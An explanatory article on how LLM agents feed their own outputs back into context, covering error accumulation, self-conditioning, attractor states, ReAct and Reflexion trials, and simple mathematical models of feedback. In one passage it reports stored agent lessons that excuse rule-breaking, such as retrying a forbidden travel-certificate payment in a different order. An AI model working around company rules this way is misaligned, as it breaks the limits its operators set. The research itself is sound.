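# Recursive self-prompt amplification: how language-model agents compound their own outputs

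## What the loop is and what counts as amplification

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to complete a task. The model writes some text, often a command. The program runs the command, adds the command and its result to the model's next input, and calls the model again. After a few rounds, much of the model's input is its own earlier output. Recursive self-prompt amplification happens when some feature of that output (a mistake, a phrase, a theme, a useful trick) increases the chance of more like it in the next round, so that the feature grows as the loop runs. The phrase is descriptive and not an established term. Researchers write about the subject under names such as self-conditioning, context contamination, attractor states and semantic collapse, which overlap in meaning but aren't quite the same.

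### Tokens, contexts and fixed weights

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Given a list of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the list, and runs the model again. So even a single reply of five hundred tokens involves a small loop of five hundred steps, in which every step after the first depends on tokens the model has just produced.

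The context is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, and the model's own earlier outputs. A self-generated prompt is text a model wrote earlier that comes back in its own context. The context window is the maximum length of the context. Anthropic compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text that developers train the model on. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities. The weights don't change in ordinary use.

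A model's behaviour changes even when its weights don't, because its output probabilities also depend on the context, which is different at every step. If a model is given a page of ten correctly answered sums, it will generally assign different probabilities to the eleventh answer than if three of the ten were wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a hypothesis for why wrong answers lead to more wrong answers. Much of training consists of predicting the most likely next token given the text so far, and a text with many errors is more likely to continue with another. For example, a student who has already got three exam answers wrong is more likely to get others wrong.

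Agent builders rely on the same property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent loop in which a frozen model acts better in later rounds because its context now includes error messages and reflections. Its example is Reflexion, a method in which the model writes notes on a failed attempt and receives them before the next one.

### The agent loop, turn by turn

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the model can request, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its actions and determines what goes into the next context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns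 either a final message or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these calls.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the cycle in one line. Let C(t) be the context at step t, a(t) the action the model writes, and o(t) the observation, meaning the result that comes back. Then

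C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

where ⊕ means "followed by". An invented example shows the line at work. A user asks how many orders a shop shipped in March, and the agent can run commands on a folder of files. C(0) holds the instructions, the list of tools and the question.

- **Turn 1.** The model guesses at a file name: a(0) is a command to count the lines in march.csv. The result o(0) is an error message, "no such file". The harness appends both, which gives C(1).
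- **Turn 2.** With the error in its context, the model asks for a list of the folder's contents, a(1). The result o(1) shows orders_03.csv and orders_04.csv. The harness appends again, which gives C(2).
- **Turn 3.** The model counts the lines in orders_03.csv, a(2), and the result o(2) is 413. From C(3) it answers "413 orders" and stops.

The first line of the file is a row of column headings, so the right answer is 412. The error message in turn 1 was external feedback, information the model did not write, and it led the agent to correct its approach. The agent received no such feedback about the miscount. If the user now asks about April, the harness sends the whole history again, including a worked example of counting the headings as an order.

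Only what the harness sends carries over from one call to the next. Bolin explains that Codex's requests are stateless, so the harness resends the conversation every time. Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse the computation for that prefix, which any edit to earlier text would prevent. When a setting such as the working directory changes partway through, Codex appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier one. This also gives developers a reason to leave failed attempts in place, and Gumaan reports that almost every agent framework appends the failed action word for word.

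### Four forms of the loop

In the shop example, the transcript only grows, so a mistake from turn 1 is still in the context at turn 80, along with everything that later contradicted it.

A replacement loop keeps only the latest output, which becomes the whole of the next prompt apart from a fixed instruction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, write this as text(i+1) = LLM(task, text(i)), where the task might be to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and run the chain for 50 rounds. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, uses nearly the same formula, a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where F is an instruction template plus one call to the model. Anything a round leaves out is lost to later rounds, because their prompts don't include the original text.

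Long tasks outgrow any context window, so agents usually rely on a memory that the model writes for itself. Anthropic describes two versions, compaction and note-taking. In compaction, the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the limit, and a fresh context starts from the summary. The programming agent Claude Code also carries over the five files it opened most recently. In note-taking, the agent keeps a file outside the context and loads it again later, as a Claude agent playing Pokémon did to keep tallies over thousands of game steps. In both versions, the model decides what the next context will contain. In the shop example, a summary might well keep "March: 413 orders" and drop the file listing needed to check it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) uses the term "context collapse" for the loss of detail through repeated rewriting. Codex's early compaction produced a readable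 summary, but Bolin reports that the current version returns an encrypted item, which makes it harder for an outsider to follow a feature from one context into the next.

The remaining form is a conversation between two copies of a model, in which each copy's output arrives as the other's incoming message. A post on the Alignment Forum, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, used a simple setup of 30 turns, an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and five open-ended starting prompts such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." One of the conversations ended with both copies repeating the same two lines, which began "Grades are local," back and forth. With no tools or test results, the models supply all the new text in the context after the opening prompt.

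Working agents mix these forms. Codex, for example, adds to a transcript until the conversation passes a set length, then compacts it and starts a new one.

### The self-prompting programs of 2023

People began to build such loops for their own sake in the spring of 2023. Konwinski (2023) published "recursive prompts", which instruct a model to return the same prompt with its variables updated. A short script then feeds the output back in. The demonstration computed the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Konwinski credits Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* with exploring the idea in detail. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a user's goal into smaller tasks and work through them without further instructions. It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site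 GitHub, but users soon found that it tended to get stuck in loops.

### Amplification and its look-alikes

Konwinski's Fibonacci prompt also shows that not every fed-back error grows. At the sixteenth response the model gave 2504 instead of 2584. Konwinski noticed that after an error like this the model sometimes got the next numbers right. If it had only been adding the numbers in its prompt, the wrong value would have made every later sum wrong. Konwinski's explanation is that the model had memorised the sequence and was partly reciting it.

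Feeding a model's outputs back into its context amplifies a feature only when the feature's presence there makes it more likely or more intense in the next output, so that it grows over rounds. Gain is how strongly a feature in the context comes through in the next output. The feature grows when gain is above one and fades when it is below one.

Amplification is most easily confused with accumulation, in which errors add up over many steps while the chance of an error at each step stays the same. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. From this, Sinha and colleagues derive the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake at success rate s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, the probability of finishing without a mistake falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after 693. Long tasks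 can therefore go badly wrong without any feedback.

Suppose instead, with made-up figures, that the error rate starts at 1% and every error in the context adds one percentage point to the rate for all later steps. After 100 steps the expected number of errors is about 1.7, against 1 under pure accumulation, a gap that would be hard to notice in a handful of runs. After 300 steps it is about 19 against 3. A rising error rate doesn't by itself show that earlier errors cause later ones, since models also tend to do worse as contexts get longer, whatever the contexts contain. Separating the two explanations requires varying the errors in the history while holding its length fixed, as Sinha and colleagues did. They were testing for what they call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err when its context contains its own earlier errors.

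Context contamination is closely related to amplification. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, uses the term for the harm that a failed attempt left in the context does to the next one. In Yang's model, each step of a task fails at a base rate ε₀, which rises to ε₁ after any failed attempt. Further failures don't raise the rate again, so the model makes a weaker claim than growth from round to round.

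Plain repetition also differs from amplification. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, by Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, studies texts that lead any model receiving them to answer with nearly the same text. Such a text can survive for many rounds without becoming more intense, which amounts to a gain of about one. An agent may also repeat a command simply because it was the most likely command all along. Repetition becomes amplification when each copy in the context raises the probability of another copy. Checking for this requires comparing the model's probabilities with the copy present and with it absent, since a transcript alone is not enough to tell.

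Convergence concerns where a loop ends up. An attractor is a state or region that a repeated process tends to reach from many starting points and then stay in. Perez and colleagues look for attractors by starting chains from texts that differ widely in length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity, and checking how much the final text still depends on the first. If it barely depends on the first, the attractor is strong. Tacheny sorts loops into contractive ones, which settle into one region of meaning, oscillatory ones, which cycle among several, and exploratory ones, which never settle. A loop can converge without amplifying anything. For example, if insulting and polite texts both end up polite, the insults have faded. A loop can also converge because one theme crowds out the rest, in which case amplification is the cause and the attractor is where it stops. Readers of work on attractors,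 such as *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), therefore have to check which of the two processes produced each end state.

The definition of amplification also covers improvements. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, built an agent that stores records of its successful runs and retrieves the relevant ones as examples for new tasks. These examples lead to more successes, which supply more examples, in what they call a "positive feedback loop". On ALFWorld, a text-based test of finding and moving objects, the success rate rose from 73% to 89%, a bigger improvement than they got by replacing the underlying model, gpt-4o-mini, with the stronger gpt-4o. The agent stored only runs that the test environment had marked as successes, so external feedback filtered what went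 back in. When they ran the same procedure five times on a database-query test, the results differed noticeably, in part because the loop amplified chance differences among the first stored examples, which influenced all those collected later.

### Retraining is a different loop

Older research looks at models that learn from their own output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model that tags photographs. Users post the tagged pictures online, and the developer collects them to train the next version. Suppose the pictures of doctors and nurses look alike and nurses outnumber doctors two to one. A model that always picks the likeliest tag will label every new picture "nurse", so the next training set will have a larger share of nurses, whereas a model that picks tags in proportion to their frequency will keep the ratio at two to one.

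Taori and Hashimoto also prove that the total bias is bounded. If each round of training adds at most δ of bias, and each round's new data consist of m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the total bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds there are. When m and k are equal, the limit is 2δ.

In that loop, each round takes a new training run that changes the weights, and the result affects everyone who uses the new version. In a prompt loop, the weights stay fixed, a round can take seconds, and the effect is limited to the current context and any notes or summaries the agent saves for later. What models produce can narrow without retraining. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran groups of three model instances for up to 1,000 rounds with fixed weights. The vocabulary kept growing while the range of meaning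 stayed narrow, which they attribute to "recursive self-conditioning alone". A single model fed its own output showed a similar levelling-off.

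## What the ReAct and Reflexion trials showed

ReAct and Reflexion are two early, widely copied methods for building agents that feed the model its own writing. A ReAct agent receives everything it has thought and done so far in the current attempt. A Reflexion agent also receives short notes that it wrote after earlier failed attempts at the same task. The original trials, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. Their failure analyses and ablations (runs with one component removed) are still useful because they help distinguish the parts of a loop that correct mistakes from the parts that preserve them.

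### ReAct: thoughts that change only the context

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from an agent that receives a context c(t), consisting of past actions and observations, and picks an action from a fixed set A, such as a search of Wikipedia. ReAct widens the set to A ∪ L, where L stands for anything the model can write in ordinary language. An action from L is a "thought". It does nothing to the environment, and no observation comes back. All it does is lengthen the context:

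c(t+1) = (c(t), â(t))

Here â(t) is the thought. It might break the goal into parts, record a search result, or change the plan after a failure. It can affect the outcome only because the model receives it as input at the next step, so every thought is a self-generated prompt.

ReAct was tested on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with its weights fixed. The prompt included a few complete example runs written by people. Two of the tests involved looking things up. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia pages, and in FEVER, it judges whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. The agent could search for a page, look for a string on it, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but has no tools, and with an agent called Act, which had the tools but wrote no thoughts.

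ReAct answered 27.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought and 25.7% for Act, which takes actions without writing thoughts. On FEVER, ReAct scored 60.9%, chain-of-thought 56.3% and Act 58.9%. Adding thoughts to actions therefore raised accuracy by about two points on both tests. Extra steps helped very little. Only 0.84% of the correct HotpotQA runs took seven steps, so an agent still searching at that point had probably failed already. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from switching to a majority vote among chain-of-thought answers when ReAct had not answered within seven steps.

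Thoughts made a bigger difference in longer tasks. On ALFWorld, the household game, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games and the best Act prompt solved 45%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product matching a description, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time and Act 30.1%.

### Fewer inventions, more loops

Yao and colleagues then hand-labelled 200 HotpotQA transcripts, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones from each of ReAct and chain-of-thought. Hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain-of-thought's. Most of the remaining failures were searches that found nothing useful, or answers that were right but didn't match the official wording. Overall, both methods failed on about seven questions in ten.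 If the sample is representative, reasoning errors caused ReAct to fail on roughly 34% of all questions and chain-of-thought on roughly 11%.

The reasoning-error category includes runs in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and never escaped the loop. Yao and colleagues call this pattern frequent and specific to ReAct, but they don't count it separately, so looping could account for most of the 47% or only a modest part.

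Two of their ALFWorld transcripts show such a loop. The task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. An Act agent picked up the knife and tried to clean it at the sink without first going there. The game returned "Nothing happens." The agent then cycled through the same six commands three times before the transcript ended. The other agent did write thoughts, but its prompt limited them to restating the current goal. It wrote that it needed "to find a clean knife", picked up an unwashed one and put it on the countertop. When the game did not end, it alternated between writing that it needed to put the knife there and trying to do so, which failed five times in a row. Yao and colleagues suspect that the words "clean knife" led the model to treat the knife as already clean. Both agents received external feedback at every turn, but "Nothing happens" does not explain why a command failed.

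Neither transcript is enough to show amplification, since the repeated commands may have been the most likely ones from the start. The agents used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and Yao and colleagues suspect that this caused the looping.

One failing ALFWorld run gives better evidence that thoughts steer what comes later. A person deleted a false sentence from the agent's thought at step 17 and added hints to its thought at step 23, and the agent went on to succeed. The weights and the game were the same, so the edited text made the difference. Still, this was a single run, and the hints were external feedback, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from removing the model's own mistake.

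### Did the examples do the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubt that the thoughts explain ReAct's success. They point to the example runs in the prompt, which for ALFWorld always came from the same type of task as the one the agent had to solve. They reran the game with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, changing only the examples:

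| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

In the bottom row, an agent that had to put an object somewhere almost always failed after seeing two examples of examining an object under a lamp, even though ALFWorld's task types share most of their commands. The placebo row is less clear. Thoughts containing no information worked about as well as real ones for both GPT-3.5 models and better for GPT-4, but Claude Opus lost nearly half its successes. GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60 games per condition, so a difference of ten percentage points is six games.

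Similar examples can't explain the gap between ReAct and Act in the original trial, because both prompts used the same example runs and differed only in whether they contained thoughts. The models probably needed closely matching examples to succeed at all, and thoughts seem to have helped further, though perhaps less through their content than the ReAct paper assumed. Verma and colleagues tested one game with models that are now old, so their figures are weak evidence of how much current agents depend on examples.

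Their explanation is still relevant to loops. They conclude that the model was largely imitating whatever its context contained. If so, it should also imitate its own transcript, which after thirty steps can be longer than the examples and matches the task even more closely. After four failed attempts, the transcript contains four examples of failure for the model to imitate.

### Reflexion: what passes from one trial to the next

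Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, put a second loop around the first one. It has three roles, each of which can be a call to a language model:

- **The actor** attempts the task, often as a ReAct agent.
- **The evaluator** scores the attempt. Depending on the task, it may be a comparison with the right answer, a hand-written rule, a set of program tests or another model call.
- **The self-reflection model** receives the failed transcript, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try next.

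After the first trial, the evaluator scores the transcript, and the self-reflection model uses the transcript and score to write a note. The harness stores the note in memory and resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the note in its context. This repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. Memory holds at most one to three notes, and in ALFWorld it keeps only the latest three.

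An agent's own text therefore returns to its prompt in two ways. Within an ALFWorld trial, the whole transcript returns at every step, as in ReAct. Between trials, the harness discards the transcript and keeps only the reflection. A stuck agent thus starts the next trial without its forty useless commands but with whatever it wrote about them.

Shinn and colleagues write that the evaluator's signal is "amplified" into language, meaning that a single bit, pass or fail, becomes a paragraph of advice. This differs from amplification with a gain above one, because nothing has to grow from trial to trial. The conversion is risky because the bit contains no information about why the attempt failed. The model has to explain the failure using the transcript and its own guesswork, and a bad guess enters the next context in the same form as a good one.

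In one of Reflexion's ALFWorld examples, the agent's reflection combined a doubtful diagnosis with a correct fact from the environment. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2, wrote that it had found a lamp, and twice tried to use it without result. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. In the next trial it went straight to desk 1, again took the mug first, and succeeded.

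### Who tells the agent that it failed

With GPT-3 as the model, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials. ReAct alone, which got the same resets but no notes, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished about 22 points lower. The notes therefore probably explain the gap.

ALFWorld signals when an attempt succeeds but not when it fails, so Shinn and colleagues set a rule for ending hopeless attempts. If the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions, the trial ended and the agent reflected. The rule is in effect a loop detector outside the model. The agents with the knife needed such a check because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the repetition.

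On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the official one after each trial and told the agent only whether it was right. A ReAct agent's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions with GPT-4, and from 30% to 55% with the older text-davinci-003. The agent stopped retrying a question once it answered correctly, so accuracy could not fall from one trial to the next. Someone using an agent to answer a question usually has no official answer to check against.

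A right-or-wrong signal can lead an agent to the correct answer even when its reasoning is poor. One question asked whether Pete Doherty or Jonny Craig had been in more bands. The agent answered Doherty, and the grader rejected it, which left Craig as the only other option. On the second trial, the agent credited both men with seven bands but concluded that Craig had been in more, and the grader accepted the answer.

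Shinn and colleagues have some evidence that the written reflection contributes more than the pass-or-fail bit. On a version of the test where the agent received the relevant Wikipedia text, they compared an agent that carried over its last transcript with one that also reflected on it, and reflection added 8 points. They also found that agents without any memory never solved, on a later trial, a HotpotQA question they had failed on the first, even though each trial began with a fresh context and tokens were chosen with some randomness. This matters when reading transcripts of repeated failure, because a model can make the same mistake again and again without any earlier copy of it to imitate.

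Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 WebShop shopping tasks and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They attribute this to the shop's search engine, which requires precise and varied queries, and conclude that Reflexion can't handle tasks that need a lot of exploration. A failed purchase can also have many causes (the query, the product, the size, the colour), and the model had to guess which one was responsible.

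### Tests and reflection, separately and together

Programming gave Shinn and colleagues a way to take the loop apart. Before attempting a problem, the model wrote up to six unit tests, each of which runs the program on some input and checks the output. If the program failed any of them, the model reflected and revised the code. If it passed them all, the loop stopped. They removed each component in turn on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, with GPT-4 as the model:

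| Version | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no loop | 0.60 | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 0.52 | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 0.60 | 30 |
| Tests and reflection | 0.68 | 34 |

Reflection on its own made the programs worse. Without tests, the agent couldn't determine whether its current program was correct, so it kept making harmful edits instead of stopping. This decline may be accumulation rather than amplification, because if each edit has the same small chance of breaking a correct program, a few rounds are enough to lose four problems. Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers, has the same problem of deciding when to stop.

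Tests alone didn't improve the result: the tests and the compiler caught errors, but the model's revisions didn't address them. Only the full version beat a single attempt. The differences from a single attempt were four problems in either direction, so the ablation is better evidence for the order of the four versions than for the size of the gaps, and even the order could change in a rerun.

The full loop also did well on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, where it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because the tests the model wrote were less reliable. Of the MBPP programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Passing ended the loop, so the agent submitted those wrong programs as final answers. When an MBPP program failed the tests, it was actually correct 59%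 of the time, so the agent often tried to explain a mistake it hadn't made.

Bad tests can't be the full explanation, because Reflexion improved on the Rust version of MBPP, from 70.9% to 75.4%, with about the same rate of false passes. Starting accuracy probably matters too. If roughly 84% of accepted programs are correct, and a smaller share of rejected ones, the loop's final accuracy can't exceed 84%. That leaves less room for improvement for a model that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 71%.

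These results also show why self-written tests are only partly external feedback. The model writes the expected output, and the computer supplies the actual one. A mismatch shows that the test or the program is wrong, but not which one. If the model has misread the problem, it may well repeat the mistake in both, and the program will then pass. A compiler error or a grader with the official answer doesn't have this weakness, because the model doesn't supply the standard the program is checked against.

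Researchers still dispute how much reflection adds once good tests are available. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion and two other elaborate agents on HumanEval and compared them with much simpler alternatives. One alternative called the model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests supplied with the problem, raising the randomness slightly each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run than it did. The researchers conclude that the value of reflection for writing code is an open question, though they allow that it may help on harder problems.

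That seems at odds with the Rust ablation, where tests without reflection did not help. The harder Rust problems may explain the difference. Or the Rust agent may have been revising its failed program, while the plain alternative started over from the original problem. If a failed program in the context makes the next attempt worse, reflection in Rust was partly repairing damage that a clean start would have avoided. Neither trial directly compared revising with starting over.

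### Reflections that repeat the mistake

Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran Reflexion in *MAR* and replicated its main result, with slightly smaller gains. Scores rose from 32% to 44% on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, compared with 34% to 51% for Shinn and colleagues, and from 81.7% to 89.4% on HumanEval with GPT-4. But they also found that reflections often restated the faulty reasoning or defended it with similar reasoning, and that the HumanEval agent sometimes reproduced an identical faulty loop or off-by-one error after reflecting on it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found a similar pattern. Reflection raised pass rates for every model, yet 85% of attempts after reflection repeated the original category of failure.

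Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, re-examined the public logs of Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They called an agent's memory frozen if at least half of its reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. Of the 50 ALFWorld games that needed any reflection, 16 had frozen memories, and none of the 121 reflections in those games named the right object. In one game the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the game restated the real task at every reset. Zero out of 121 is suspicious because a mix-up between log entries and task files would produce the same result. With the newer GPT-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object.

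Games with frozen memories took 7.6 trials on average, against 1.5 for the other games. A game's difficulty could easily explain both the frozen memory and the slow progress, so Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 games again and wiped the memory before every trial. Two games that had taken seven and eight trials with memory now took one each, while the other 14 remained unsolved after ten trials. The notes were very likely doing harm in those two games. In the rest, the repeated notes look more like a symptom of an agent that was stuck anyway. They may even have helped a little, since the original agents apparently solved most of these games eventually.

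They also found that memories froze much more often on WebShop (82% of the tasks that needed reflection) than on HumanEval (17%), and attributed the difference to the feedback. A failed unit test identifies an input and a wrong output, while WebShop returns little more than success or failure. The tasks differ in many other ways, but the explanation fits the rest of the evidence, including the agents that repeatedly got the response "Nothing happens".

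### What current agents have kept

ReAct's loop is now the usual design for an agent, and the Codex harness that Bolin describes has the same structure. Both ReAct and Reflexion still serve as baselines. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested them on three recent open models over ten rounds. With Gemma-4-31B, ReAct solved 72.7% of ALFWorld tasks and Reflexion solved 98.0%. On WebShop, Gemma scored 43.3% with ReAct and 50.0% with Reflexion, and the other two models gained 11 to 12 points, so the 2023 stall there wasn't permanent. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, Gemma scored almost the same with ReAct (44.2%) as with Reflexion (44.5%).

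Newer agents have mostly kept Reflexion's idea of written lessons, which they store and apply to other tasks as well as to retries of the same one. A bad lesson can therefore affect more tasks. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest version on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with company rules. The agent attempted each task once, wrote lessons from its own transcript without being told the right answer, and could use those lessons when it attempted the tasks again. Average success rose only from 76.4% to 77.7%.

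Three annotators then checked the stored lessons for a group of retail tasks with at least one failed attempt, and judged that 22% of the lessons recommended or excused the action that had been wrong. The share among all lessons is probably lower, since this sample included only tasks that had gone wrong at least once. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the rejection, the agent stores the advice to try again with the steps in a different order. In selected cases where the agent retrieved a faulty lesson, removing or correcting it made the original error less frequent.

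For an error to grow this way, the agent would also have to write new faulty lessons from the runs that the old ones spoiled. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and point out that deleting the first lesson doesn't stop it, because the spoiled transcripts are still in memory. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this idea, but the model could also produce these associations by making the same misjudgement independently each time.

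Some developers have started moving reflection out of the prompt and into training. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model critiquing its own failure rarely contradicts a tool result that looks fine but is wrong. Their method returns a failed run to its first wrong step, gives the model a written hint about how to recover, and keeps the continuation if it succeeds. They then delete the hint and train the model on what is left, so that it learns to recover without one.

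## Mathematical models of feedback through the prompt

In most of the ReAct and Reflexion transcripts, an agent that repeated a mistake may have copied it from its context or made it again independently. Mathematical models can't show which happened in a given run, but they can show what each explanation implies for long runs and repeated attempts. The simplest model assumes that the context has no influence.

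### Errors without feedback

Sinha and colleagues derive the formula for pure accumulation by assuming that each step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and that a single error fails the whole task. Under these assumptions, a model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps at an overall success rate of s. When p is close to one, ln(p) is nearly −(1 − p), so the task length at a 50% success rate is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the task length. For example, raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% increases the length from about 69 steps to 138.

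Assuming that every error is fatal is too pessimistic for an agent with feedback. If the agent in the shop example repairs nine out of ten of its errors, as it repaired the wrong file name, then at 99% accuracy per step only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting mistake. The task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success then rises to 693 steps.

Assuming constant accuracy, by contrast, underestimates later errors if accuracy falls over time. In Sinha and colleagues' test, a model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below one half within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop. Qwen3-32B's accuracy instead declined from turn to turn, partly because of self-conditioning.

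### Gain, saturation and fading

Gain is easiest to see in a replacement loop, where each prompt keeps only the latest output. Suppose each rewrite multiplies the number of exclamation marks in a text by a gain g. After ten rounds, the text has about 11% of its original exclamation marks if g = 0.8, and about six times as many as it started with if g = 1.2.

In a growing transcript, earlier occurrences stay in the context and add to each other's effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that each occurrence of a stock phrase triples the odds that the next output contains it. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. One occurrence raises them to 3 to 99, which is a probability of 2.9%. After n occurrences the odds are 3^n/99:

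| Occurrences in the context | Probability in the next output | Average wait for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 rounds |
| 1 | 2.9% | 34 rounds |
| 2 | 8.3% | 12 rounds |
| 3 | 21% | 4.7 rounds |
| 4 | 45% | 2.2 rounds |
| 5 | 71% | 1.4 rounds |

In this loop, the phrase takes 100 rounds on average to appear once, then only about 53 more to appear another four times. Someone reading the transcript would probably look for a cause near the point where the phrase took over, even though the same rule had applied since the first round.

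Tripling the odds nearly triples a small probability, but it raises a high one by much less, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The sixth occurrence raises the probability from 71% to 88%, and the seventh only to 96%. This levelling-off is called saturation. It matters for measurement, since an extra copy of a phrase may seem to have little effect only because the phrase was already very likely.

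Whether the phrase takes over also depends on how long each copy stays in the context. The first occurrence adds 1.9 percentage points to the phrase's probability in each later round while it remains there. If the harness keeps only the last 20 outputs, that copy produces about 0.4 extra occurrences before it drops out, a gain of 0.4. Those lead to another 0.16, and so on, for a total of less than one extra occurrence, so the phrase usually fades back to its 1% base rate. If the harness keeps the last 100 outputs, the gain is 1.9, and each batch of copies produces a larger one until saturation stops the growth. The break-even point, where the gain is 1, is about 52 outputs. Even with the 20-output limit, two or three chance occurrences close together can start a takeover, because the second and third copies add more to the probability than the first.

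Mathematicians have studied similar feedback with urns. In Pólya's urn, someone draws a ball at random from a mixture of black and white, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) uses a version in which an exponent α controls how strongly a colour's numbers affect its chance of being drawn. When α is below one, the colours even out, and when it is above one, a single colour takes over. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes the same two outcomes in a model of online recommendations, where strong enough reinforcement eventually sends every click to one item.

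Pólya's original urn is the borderline case, α = 1. The share of black balls stays the same on average, but each run settles at its own value, which depends heavily on the first few draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. Runs of a loop can therefore end up far apart even when no feature has a systematic advantage.

### Contaminated retries

The feedback in Yang's Context-Contaminated Restart Model is much simpler: the first failure raises the error rate per step from ε₀ to ε₁, and it stays there. An attempt consists of T steps, all of which must succeed, so a whole attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T the first time and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T afterwards. The agent fails K times in a row only if the first attempt fails and the K − 1 contaminated attempts fail too, so

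P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

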